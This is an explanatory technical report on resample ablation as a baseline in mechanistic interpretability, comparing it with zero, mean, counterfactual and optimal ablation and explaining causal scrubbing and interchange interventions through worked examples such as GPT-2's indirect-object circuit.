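# Resample ablation as a baseline for interventions on neural networks

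## What is resample ablation, and what would make it the privileged baseline?

Resample ablation is a way to find out what one part of a trained neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the part's activations (the numbers it computes) with its activations from another input, and looks at how the output changes. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, attributes much of the technique's popularity to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. That method tests an explanation of a network by resampling the activations that, if the explanation is right, can change without affecting the network's behaviour. Interchange interventions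 also replace activations from one input with activations from another, with both inputs chosen by the researcher.

A neural network computes its output through a series of intermediate calculations. The numbers that a part of the network produces for a given input are that part's activation. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can replace, such as a neuron, a whole layer, an attention head (in a language model, a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another), or a single direction in the space of activations. Ablating a component means replacing its activation during a run to remove the information it carries about the input. If this makes the output worse, the component was contributing to it.

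An ablation has to replace a component's output with some value, because later calculations use a number in that place. Setting the output to zero is also a replacement, since later calculations still compute with the zero. The replacement value, or the distribution it is drawn from, is the baseline.

### Three baselines in one notation

The notation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes the options easiest to compare. On the input $x$, the network $M$ has output $M(x)$ and its component $A$ has activation $A(x)$. Then $M_A(x, a)$ is the output when the network runs on $x$ with $A$ set to $a$. Calculations before $A$ run as normal, $a$ replaces $A(x)$, and later calculations use the altered values. Setting $a = A(x)$ gives back $M(x)$.

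The input $x$ on which the network runs is the base input. The three common baselines differ only in what they put in the second slot:

- Zero ablation is $M_A(x, 0)$.
- Mean ablation is $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$, where the expectation is the component's average activation over some distribution of inputs.
- Resample ablation is $M_A(x, A(x'))$, where the source input $x'$ is a random draw, independent of $x$, from a source distribution.

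In Li and Janson's versions, the source distribution is the task distribution, which is the set of inputs on which the researcher measures the behaviour. The researcher usually creates these inputs.

Mean and resample ablation start from the same collection of activations. Mean ablation averages the activations first and runs the network on the average. Resample ablation runs the network on individual activations and averages the results at the end. One might expect this to be a technicality, and a small calculation shows that it isn't. Li and Janson score a component by its ablation loss gap,

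$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(M^{\setminus A}) - \mathcal{P}(M),$$

where $M^{\setminus A}$ is the network with $A$ ablated and $\mathcal{P}$ is the expected loss, which they measure against the intact network's own predictions. Take squared distance as the loss. The intact network matches itself perfectly, so $\Delta$ is just the expected squared distance between the ablated output and the original one. Now suppose that everything downstream of $A$ is linear, so that $M_A(x, a) = Wa + b(x)$ for a fixed matrix $W$, and let $A(X)$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The term $b(x)$ cancels, and the three gaps are

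$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = \operatorname{tr}(W \Sigma W^\top), \qquad \Delta_{\text{zero}} = \operatorname{tr}(W \Sigma W^\top) + \lVert W\mu \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{resample}} = 2\operatorname{tr}(W \Sigma W^\top).$$

Resample ablation gives exactly twice the score of mean ablation, because two independent draws are twice as far apart, in expected squared distance, as one draw is from the average. Zero ablation gives the mean-ablation score plus a penalty that depends on how far the average activation is from zero. So the same component gets three different scores even in a linear network. Real networks are strongly nonlinear, and no fixed ratio holds between their scores.

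### One attention head on one prompt

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" should continue with "John", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), to analyze GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The model assigns each candidate next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score called a logit. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

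Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They presented these 26 heads as a circuit, meaning a subset of components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim is enough to produce a behaviour. Much later work on ablation reuses this example, although GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the IOI circuit as the most studied one in any language model.

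Wang and colleagues call heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 "Name Mover Heads". The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counting from zero. At the last word of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to the name that should come next and copy it towards the output. Suppose a researcher wants to resample-ablate head 9.9 on the Mary and John prompt.

The researcher first draws a source input at random from the IOI prompts. Suppose it is "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument, and Charlie said to", where the correct continuation is "David". The researcher runs GPT-2 small on this prompt and saves head 9.9's output at each position. If the head behaves as it usually does, its output at the final "to" promotes "David".

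Next the model runs on the Mary and John prompt. Layers 0 to 8 compute what they would have without the intervention, as do the other eleven heads of layer 9, which run in parallel with head 9.9. At head 9.9 the researcher replaces the fresh activation with the saved one, position by position. Both prompts happen to contain fourteen words and commas, so their positions match one to one, but matching positions often have little in common. For example, the source prompt has a comma where the base prompt has its second "Mary". Each head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later parts of the model take as input. The rest of layer 9 and all of layers 10 and 11 therefore compute on a total that contains a push towards "David" instead of one towards "John".

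Finally, the researcher compares the output with that of the untouched run. Head 9.9 no longer raises the score of "John", so the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" should shrink, though it probably won't collapse. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 still copy "John", and when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. The choice of metric also matters, because a boost to "David" doesn't affect the difference between "John" and "Mary". It does affect the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Li and Janson use to measure how far the model's whole set of next-token probabilities has moved.

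The result of a single run depends on the random draw. The drawn prompt might also have had the answer "John", so that the replacement changed almost nothing, or it might have had the answer "Mary", so that the replacement pushed the output towards the wrong name. The researcher therefore has to average the results over many base inputs and many draws. Under zero ablation, head 9.9 would have added nothing to the residual stream, and under mean ablation it would have added the same blend of many names every time.

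Prompts rarely align as neatly as these two. When the source prompt is longer than the base prompt, Li and Janson use only its first tokens, and when it is shorter, they pad it on the left. They chose this method after trying others. For mean ablation, they compute a separate average for each position over 20,000 samples. They pool the late positions because only the longest prompts reach them, and an average over very few prompts would reveal which prompt it came from.

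### Total and partial ablation

That last precaution reflects Li and Janson's formal distinction between total and partial ablations. An ablation is total if the replacement is statistically independent of the base input, and partial if the replacement can still depend on it. A total ablation has the form $M_A(X, \tilde{A})$ with $\tilde{A} \perp X$.

Zero ablation and mean ablation are total because each replaces the activation with a value that is the same for every input. Resample ablation is total because $x'$ is drawn independently of $x$, so head 9.9's activation on the "David" prompt carries no information about Mary, John or the apple. Adding random noise to $A(x)$ is only partial, because the result still contains information about the original activation.

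The other important partial method is counterfactual ablation, in which the researcher makes the source input by changing only the parts of the base input that matter to the task. An example is "When Charlie and David went to the store, Charlie gave the apple to". Li and Janson write this method as $M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$, where $\pi$ is the rule that turns each prompt into its counterfactual input. The original names are gone, but the store, the apple and the sentence order stay the same, which is often the purpose. Li and Janson point out that the replacement may therefore give the model information about $x$ that helps with the task.

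The literature uses "resample ablation" both for replacing an activation with one from an independently drawn input and for replacing it with one from a paired counterfactual. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give it as another name for activation patching, which overwrites activations with saved ones from a different input, and they recommend choosing two prompts that differ in some key fact. Miller and colleagues use the term for replacing an activation with one from a "corrupted" input, which resembles the base input but differs in some crucial respect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the replacement comes from each input's paired counterfactual, which makes it a partial ablation by Li and Janson's definition. Readers therefore have to check how the source input was chosen. In the strict sense the term covers only the independent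 draw, and "counterfactual ablation" is a clearer name for the paired version.

"Total" also overstates the definition, which requires only that the replacement be independent of the particular base input. The replacement can still contain a lot of information about the task. Every IOI prompt stops where a name is due, so any information head 9.9 carries about that will also be in its activation on any other IOI prompt. Miller and colleagues give the general rule that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the distribution and keep what is constant. Zero ablation deletes both the varying and the constant information.

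### Four requirements for a privileged baseline

Researchers can choose a baseline that suits the job, but a privileged baseline would be correct whatever their question. A result from any other baseline would then count as an approximation or a mistake. Li and Janson observe that the field has no consensus on best practice, let alone a test for whether a baseline is privileged. The four requirements below were devised for this report and are not a standard the field has adopted, but each addresses a difficulty that ablation studies run into.

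1. It leaves the network in states it visits. Training shapes how a network responds to the activations that occur in training. If an ablation forces in something else, the output may reflect nothing more than how the network happens to behave in unfamiliar territory. This applies to the network's state as a whole as well as to the replaced value. A perfectly ordinary activation for head 9.9 can end up next to activations in other heads that never accompany it on any real input. A state of this kind, with parts that come from different inputs, is a mixed state.

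2. It leaves the researcher no free choice. Miller and colleagues list six decisions behind any ablation of a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which value to write in, at which token positions, whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same set of decisions. No baseline can settle all six. A privileged one would at least settle the value completely, so that two researchers who ablate the same component on the same task must write in the same thing, or draw it from the same distribution.

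3. Its result does not depend on how the network is divided into components. As Li and Janson note, many different diagrams describe the same network equally well, from one that shows every addition and multiplication to one that shows only heads and layers. Wang and colleagues treat head 9.9 as one component. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counts every channel of every head separately, which on GPT-2 small's dimensions turns the same head into 64 components. To ablate the head and to ablate all 64 of its channels is to remove the same thing under two descriptions, and the two results should agree.

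4. It measures a component's importance better than its rivals do. This is the hardest to apply, since it presupposes some idea of importance that doesn't come from the baseline itself. Li and Janson define the quantity they are after as the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without the component, and they concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure is the correct one. The Name Mover Heads show why. Knocking them all out costs 5% of the logit difference. One can read that as a fair score, because the model manages nearly as well without them, or as a gross underestimate, because in an undisturbed run they are the heads that deliver the name. Any claim that resampling measures importance better has to say which of these it means. It also has to hold against counterfactual ablation and against Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation,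 which replaces the activation with whatever constant does the least damage, as well as against zero and the mean.

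## Why use an activation from another input rather than a fixed value?

Redwood Research's case for resampling starts from the point that a researcher has to know what claim an ablation should test before choosing a baseline. Suppose a researcher says that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour. Taken literally, this could mean that the network never uses the component's activations. One test would be to replace them with huge numbers, or with NaN, the value that computers return for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. This would destroy the behaviour, because later calculations take in the component's output even when it contains nothing useful. People who call a component unimportant don't normally mean that the behaviour would survive such a replacement.

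Redwood Research therefore proposes a weaker claim, that the behaviour may depend on the distribution of the component's activations, such as their usual size, but not on which input produced them. For example, an attention head might add a vector of about the same length to the residual stream on every prompt, and later layers might work properly only when it does. The network would then depend on the head even though the head carried no information about the prompt that helps with the task.

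A random draw turns this claim into an experiment almost word for word. The intact network computes $M_A(X, A(X))$ and the resample-ablated one $M_A(X, A(X'))$, with $X$ and $X'$ drawn independently from the same distribution. The activations in the second slot have exactly the same distribution in both cases, and only their connection to $X$ has gone. If the network performs worse without that connection, it was using it. (This assumes that nothing else goes wrong when an activation from $X'$ meets activations from $X$, which is the problem of mixed states.)

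Zero and mean ablation cut the component's connection to $X$, but they also reduce its whole distribution of activations to a single point, so a drop in performance could come from either change. Redwood Research's central complaint is that the researcher wants to know whether the component's information matters in this network but ends up testing a slightly different network.

### Three objections to zero and mean ablation

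Redwood Research describes three ways in which replacing an activation with a fixed value can mislead. The simplest is that the value may be unlike anything the component ever produces. If a component's activation is a pair of numbers, its activations on many inputs can be plotted as points on a plane. Zero may be far from all of these points, and so may their average, which falls in the empty middle if the points form a ring. Training gives us no reason to expect the later layers to handle such values sensibly, so the ablated network could do worse than it should, or better. Redwood Research allows that zero is slightly more reasonable if training included dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, but adds that it's rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally.

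McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reach the same view in a study of a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They compare zero, the mean, resampling, and activations from an input with added noise, and call resampling "probably the most principled" of the four. Resampling uses activations that occur naturally, so it's more likely to preserve oddities such as the extreme values found in large language models' activations.

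Fixed values can also raise or lower measured performance. Redwood Research gives the example of a regression model (one that predicts a number) whose answers happen to be larger when a certain component is set to its average activation. Suppose this mean ablation raises the answers by 2, and the component is unimportant on the data being tested. On inputs where the model usually guesses 3 too high, the error grows to 5, and the component looks useful. On inputs where the model usually guesses 3 too low, the error falls to 1, and the component looks harmful. Both conclusions are wrong, and a researcher who doesn't know about the shift can't correct for it. Resampling avoids both mistakes because, if the component is unimportant, the network does equally well with any of the component's ordinary activations.

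The last objection is that a fixed value removes variation the network may rely on. Redwood Research imagines a network with three components, M1, M2 and M3, that was trained with dropout. It normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but when dropout zeroes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's average activation is zero, zero and mean ablation both recreate the situation that the network learned to handle. M3 takes over, the loss hardly changes, and the researcher concludes that M2 did nothing. Under resample ablation, M2 still appears active, so M3 doesn't take over. The network uses M2's information about the wrong input, and performance drops.

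Redwood Research concedes that this example is somewhat unrealistic. However, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more and made up for part of the loss, even though the model was trained without dropout. Backups therefore seem to be a normal feature of language models, which makes the example more realistic in that respect. But the finding also makes the example less useful, because McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation. The effect was strongest at the middle layers, where the backup attention layer and a weakening of other layers that normally suppress the top prediction together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Since backups respond to resampled activations too, resampling can't be relied on to reveal the importance of a component that has a backup.

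### The average activation and the average effect

A simple example shows the difference between using the mean and resampling. A component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Only the next step uses this output, and it squares the number. In the intact network, the result is always 1.

Suppose an activation is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next step outputs 1 in both cases. The average activation is 0, so mean ablation and zero ablation both set it to 0. The next step then outputs 0, which it never does without ablation. Resample ablation sets the activation to either +1 or −1, so the next step still outputs 1.

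Suppose a component's activation is always 1 or −1, and the network squares it before using it. The sign may carry information about the input, but squaring discards it, so the component doesn't matter by Redwood Research's standard. Of zero, mean and resample ablation, only resampling gives that answer, because an activation from another input still squares to 1. Mean ablation substitutes a value between −1 and 1, whose square is less than 1. If the rest of the network works only when it receives a 1, mean ablation could make a component with no useful information look vital.

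McGrath and colleagues describe this as the difference between the effect of the average activation and the average of the effects. The two results, $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ and $\mathbb{E}[M_A(x, A(X'))]$, are equal if the output is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise they can differ. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ that passes through a smooth function $f$, the gap is roughly

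$$\mathbb{E}[f(A)] - f(\mu) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2.$$

The gap grows with the curvature of $f$ and the variance of the activation. For the squaring step, the curvature is 2 and the variance is 1, so the gap is half their product, which is exactly 1.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give some evidence on how curved real networks are. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a near-identical one that had the opposite answer. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the activations of these neurons step by step from their values on one statement to their values on its partner, and measured how much individual later components contributed to the verdict at each step.

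For 68 of the 81 later components, the contribution changed nearly in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three settings, and these predicted the results at settings in between with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Where the response is this close to linear, averaging the activations should give nearly the same result as averaging the effects, and the squaring example is an extreme case. Still, this is one task, and the lines describe the contributions of single components, not the network's whole output. A curved loss can also make the two methods give different results even when the output is linear, as the squared distance did in the previous section.

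### Why resampling needs many draws

In the squaring example every draw gives the same result, but usually the result depends on the draw, as it did for head 9.9. If the next step passed the number on unchanged instead of squaring it, and the component output +1 on the base input, half of the draws would change nothing and the other half would lower the output by 2. The output would fall by 1 on average, as it would under mean ablation, although no single draw would lower it by that amount.

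Ahmad and colleagues describe ablations as doses of a signal. A dose of +1 is the component's original signal, 0 is no signal in either direction, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. In the example with +1 and −1, the dose equals the replacement value, so mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and a resampled activation gives +1 or −1. On the true/false task, they expect a resampled activation to have the dose of the statement it came from. An activation from a statement with the opposite answer would therefore reverse the signal, which is a stronger intervention than removing it.

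Similarly, according to a reply in the online exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, replacing an activation with a single resampled one takes no more compute than replacing it with the mean, but it biases the model towards one particular wrong output.

Averaging over draws removes this bias, but a precise estimate can take many draws. With $K$ independent draws for a base input, the standard error of the average effect is the standard deviation of a single draw's effect divided by $\sqrt{K}$. In the example, the standard deviation is 1, so 15 draws reduce the error to about 0.26 and 100 draws reduce it to 0.1.

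McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 other prompts. The ablated layer's direct contribution to the model's top prediction averaged about zero across these draws, as it should after an ablation. But individual draws varied a lot, and the researchers warn that the method needs a reasonably large sample. Using 15 draws for each of the 1,209 prompts in their dataset takes about 18,000 ablated runs per layer.

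If a researcher only wants an average over a large dataset, one draw per base input may be enough, because the noise cancels out across inputs. But to support a claim about a single prompt, the researcher needs many draws on that prompt. Mean ablation takes only one run per prompt in both cases, once the mean activation has been computed.

### The defence of mean ablation

Fixed values remain common. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates all its circuits with mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation in its main experiments and mean ablation as a check, though it acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

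Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply to Redwood Research in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections and the circuits would be easier to read. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple coding tasks, such as choosing the right kind of closing quotation mark, and searched automatically for the smallest circuit that could do each one. During the search, they froze every component outside the circuit at its average activation over the pretraining data. They admit that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, but argue that using the mean sacrifices little.

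They describe mean ablation as a "strictly weaker" test than replacing irrelevant components with any activation from the pretraining data, which implies that a circuit that survives resampling will also survive mean ablation. This isn't true in general. In the squaring example, a circuit that leaves out the component with outputs +1 and −1 survives resampling, because the next step still produces 1, but it fails under mean ablation. Their early results do fit the claim, since resampling was much harder to satisfy.

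The claim would hold if the loss $\ell(a)$ were a convex function of the replacement $a$, because Jensen's inequality then gives $\ell(\mathbb{E}[A]) \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(A)]$. In the squaring example, if the loss is the squared distance from the original output, then $\ell(a) = (a^2 - 1)^2$. This isn't convex, because it is 0 at $a = -1$ and $a = +1$ but 1 at $a = 0$.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports something similar in real models. Its method selects circuits while replacing all activations outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, its circuits for a task about Python docstrings scored 0.00 in two models, though a circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. So a circuit can work well with real activations from another prompt and fail completely with the mean. A corrupted prompt typically has much in common with the base input, and an independent draw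 would be a harder test, so this result doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues answer that off-distribution values only matter if the circuit depends on the components outside it. Even then, they argue, an unfamiliar value should hurt performance much more often than it helps. They also respond to the concern about unpredictable effects, saying that mean ablation may add noise and make circuits look worse than they are, but probably won't make them look better. The squaring example partly supports them. Mean ablation would force the search to keep an uninformative component, making the circuit too large, so the error would work against researchers who want to show that their circuits are small.

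The answer is much less convincing when a search chooses which components to freeze. An unfamiliar value in one arbitrary component will usually do harm, but the search compares many combinations and selects for low loss, so it can find the unusual combinations that help.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results and then ran the search on a nonsense task. Given a phrase like "when rita went to the woods," the model had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the answers, took about 10 components. It's hard to believe that the original model had a circuit for the nonsense rule.

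Drori also compared what individual components did before and after the search. One component had positive activations on male names in the original model and negative activations on female names in the pruned model. In another test, the search used only prompts about two people of opposite genders, where the right pronoun matched the first name. Many of the resulting circuits then failed on prompts about two people of the same gender, although the original model got 81% of those right. These circuits had apparently picked the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Both results illustrate Redwood Research's complaint about testing a different network.

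Drori froze components at zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at the mean, but thinks in hindsight that the mean might have given more faithful ones, so it's uncertain how large the problem is under mean ablation. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the constant being zero. A commenter on Drori's post argues that with either value, a search can remove important components whose effects happen to cancel. Resampling should make this harder, because a cancellation that works for one draw will often fail for the next.

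*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses the same weakness without resampling. Its method splits a network's weights into pieces and requires that any piece the network supposedly doesn't need can be removed partly as well as completely. It scales these pieces by random amounts between 0 and 1, and also by amounts an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible.

To address the objection about removed variation, Gao and colleagues also ablate the circuit itself, leaving the rest of the network intact, and find that performance collapses. They rightly say that this reduces the risk without eliminating it. In the network with M1, M2 and M3, for example, a wrong circuit could still pass the check. With M2 frozen at its average, M3 takes over, so the search could return M1 and M3 as the circuit. If the network can't do without M1, ablating these two would ruin performance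 and the circuit would pass, even though the intact network uses M2 and ignores M3. Ablating M3 alone would expose the mistake, because performance wouldn't change.

Gao and colleagues also argue for the mean on the grounds that it finds parts of circuits that activation patching misses. In one of their tasks, the model has to decide whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so if the replacement activations come from the other prompt, the components that copy the name to the end of the prompt still carry the right name and appear to do nothing. The average over the pretraining data doesn't contain that name, so the search has to keep these components. This is a good argument against paired prompts, but it doesn't favor the mean over independent draws from the pretraining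 data, which would almost never contain the right name either.

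## How do causal scrubbing and interchange interventions choose the replacement?

Drawing the source input at random tests whether a component carries any useful information about the base input. Researchers often have a more specific hypothesis, such as that a component holds the sum of two numbers, and they can choose the source input to test it. In an interchange intervention, the researcher uses the hypothesis to predict how a particular swap will change the output, then checks whether it does. In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes only swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right.

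### Predicting the result of a swap

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose a researcher guesses that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first, holds the sum in its activation at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. The researcher writes this guess as a causal model, here a two-step program that computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$.

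Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, $S$ takes its value from the source input, 4 + 5 = 9, while $z$ keeps its base value of 3, so the output should be 12. The researcher makes the matching swap in the network by running it on (4, 5, 6), saving the activation at $L$, and running it on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activation in place. If the guess is right, the network also outputs 12.

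A wrong guess about what $L$ holds would usually produce a different number. If later layers ignored $L$, the answer would stay at 6, and if $L$ held the complete sum, it would be 15. If $L$ held only $x$ or only $y$, the answer would be 9, because both numbers rise by 3. A source input of (7, 5, 6) would distinguish these two cases, since $x$ alone would give 12 and $y$ alone would give 9. One swap can't establish what $L$ holds, and Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs. An ordinary ablation of $L$ would show only that the network adds badly without it.

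Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words like "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A version of BERT, a language model from 2018, got 88% of new examples right, and a simpler network got 46%. The causal model computes the relation between matching phrases and combines these relations step by step. For each variable and each candidate location, they ran all one million swaps among 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly.

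They didn't expect every swap to match, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which all swaps did. For almost all variables, this set included a substantial share of the examples for BERT but was much smaller for the simpler network. They also trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a variable's value from an activation. For the relation between the sentences' object phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every location, but the swaps worked at only a few. Much of the information that a probe can find evidently doesn't affect the answer.

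Later work mostly uses a simpler score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. For one component $A$, one variable $V$ and $n$ inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x,\,x'} \mathbf{1}\big[\,M_A(x, A(x')) = H_V(x, V(x'))\,\big],$$

where $H_V(x, V(x'))$ is the causal model's output on $x$ when $V$ has the value it takes on $x'$, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

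*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows how to calculate this score and how it can make a wrong guess look better than it is. A tiny network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons and outputs "true" if their activations add up to more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks the first neuron holds the first input and the second neuron holds the second. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1), replacing the first neuron's activation with its value on the source input should then change the first input from 0 to 1 and make the output "true". But that value is 0.60, and the second neuron's activation on the base input is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

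This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of the first neuron that fails, so the IIA is 94%. But a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because "false" is the predicted answer for 12 of the 16 swaps. The 2021 study guarded against this by counting a set of examples only if at least one swap within it should change the output.

### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

The guess about the tiny network fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so the information about each input lies along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron. Distributed alignment search, the method that the 2023 paper introduces, swaps activations along such directions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a compact formula, which in the notation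 used so far is

$$\hat{a} = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,A(x) + D\,R\,A(x')\big).$$

Here $R$ rotates the activation so that the directions of interest become coordinates, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to swap and zeros everywhere else. The formula keeps the base input's values on most coordinates, takes the source input's values on the chosen ones, and rotates the result back. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, it simplifies to

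$$\hat{a} = A(x) + u\,u^\top\big(A(x') - A(x)\big),$$

so the activation moves along $u$ until it matches the source input and stays put in every other direction. Whether this is a total or a partial replacement depends on the choice of component. The swap replaces the direction completely, but it leaves most of the layer's activation as the base input produced it.

In the tiny network, undoing the 20-degree rotation gives a first coordinate that equals the first input. Swapping this coordinate in the failed example produces the same hidden activations that the network has on (1, 1). These add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". All 16 swaps now match.

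In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it by gradient descent. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust $R$ so that the outputs after swaps match the causal model's as often as possible. They tested this on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. Gradient descent found directions with an IIA of 100%. A brute-force search through groups of whole neurons reached only 60%, and the whole-neuron arrangement closest to the learned directions reached 73%.

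Since the search optimizes the agreement that IIA measures, it could in principle create a match even if the trained network has no such structure. The researchers checked this on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. The search couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer.

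Directions can also score perfectly without representing the variable they were matched to. In a BERT model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", the search found directions that behaved like an entailment variable in every swap. A second search within those directions found the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model had stored the two words side by side, and later layers computed the relation between them. The same check on the four-object network found no information about the objects' identities, so that network seems to store equality itself.

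### How causal scrubbing works

To apply causal scrubbing, the researcher draws one graph of the network's calculations and another of the proposed explanation, then maps each node of the explanation to a node of the network. Every connection in the explanation must also exist in the network. The researcher doesn't have to say how the activations encode the proposed values.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. Components $A$, $B$ and $C$ all feed into a fourth, $D$. The hypothesis is that $A$ computes whether the first number exceeds 3, $B$ computes whether the second does, and $D$ computes whether at least one condition holds. According to this hypothesis, $C$ and the third number don't matter. The behaviour to explain is the network's loss, which measures how well $D$'s answer predicts the label.

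The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each important node, it draws an input that agrees with the current one on the node's hypothesized value. For unimportant nodes it draws any input from the dataset. One run might go as follows, starting from the input (5, 6, 7) with the label "true":

1. At $D$, the hypothesized value is "true", since at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3. The algorithm draws another input for which this holds, say (8, 0, 4).
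2. At $A$, it needs an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3. It draws (4, 1, 9). Only the first number should matter to $A$, so it keeps the 4 and takes the other two numbers from a random input. $A$ then runs on, say, (4, 9, 0).
3. At $B$, it needs an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number exceeds 3, which it doesn't. It draws (7, 2, 5), keeps the 2 and takes the rest from a random input, so $B$ runs on, say, (6, 2, 1).
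4. $C$ shouldn't matter, so it runs on any input at all, say (1, 1, 2).
5. $D$ combines these three activations, and the algorithm compares its answer with the original label, "true".

None of the original numbers 5, 6 and 7 remain. If the hypothesis is right, $D$ should still answer "true", because 4 exceeds 3. If $A$ in fact checks whether the first number exceeds 5, the 4 will fail that check. The 2 will fail $B$'s check too, so $D$ will answer "false" and the loss will rise. The algorithm repeats this many times and averages the loss.

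The algorithm matches $A$ and $B$ to the same input, (8, 0, 4), so that pairs of hypothesized values occur as often as they do in the data. Redwood Research proves that this match in frequency holds at every node of the explanation, and that the draws are otherwise as random as possible. When a node has several unimportant inputs, the algorithm takes them all from one random draw, although a researcher could draw them separately.

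In the notation of resample ablation, the replacement for a component with hypothesized value $v$ is $A(x')$, where $x'$ is sampled from the source distribution restricted to inputs with $v(x') = v(x)$. If $v$ is the same for every input, as it is for a component that doesn't matter, this is ordinary resample ablation and the replacement is total. Otherwise the replacement is partial, because it still depends on the base input through $v$. If $v$ is different for every input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so an explanation under which every detail of every activation matters always passes.

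### Results on brackets and repeated text

Redwood Research scores an explanation by how much of the network's performance survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}{L_{\text{network}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}} \times 100\%.$$

$L_{\text{network}}$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after all the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the network's outputs are compared with randomly shuffled labels. An explanation scores 100% if scrubbing preserves the original loss and 0% if it raises the loss to the shuffled level, though scores can fall outside this range.

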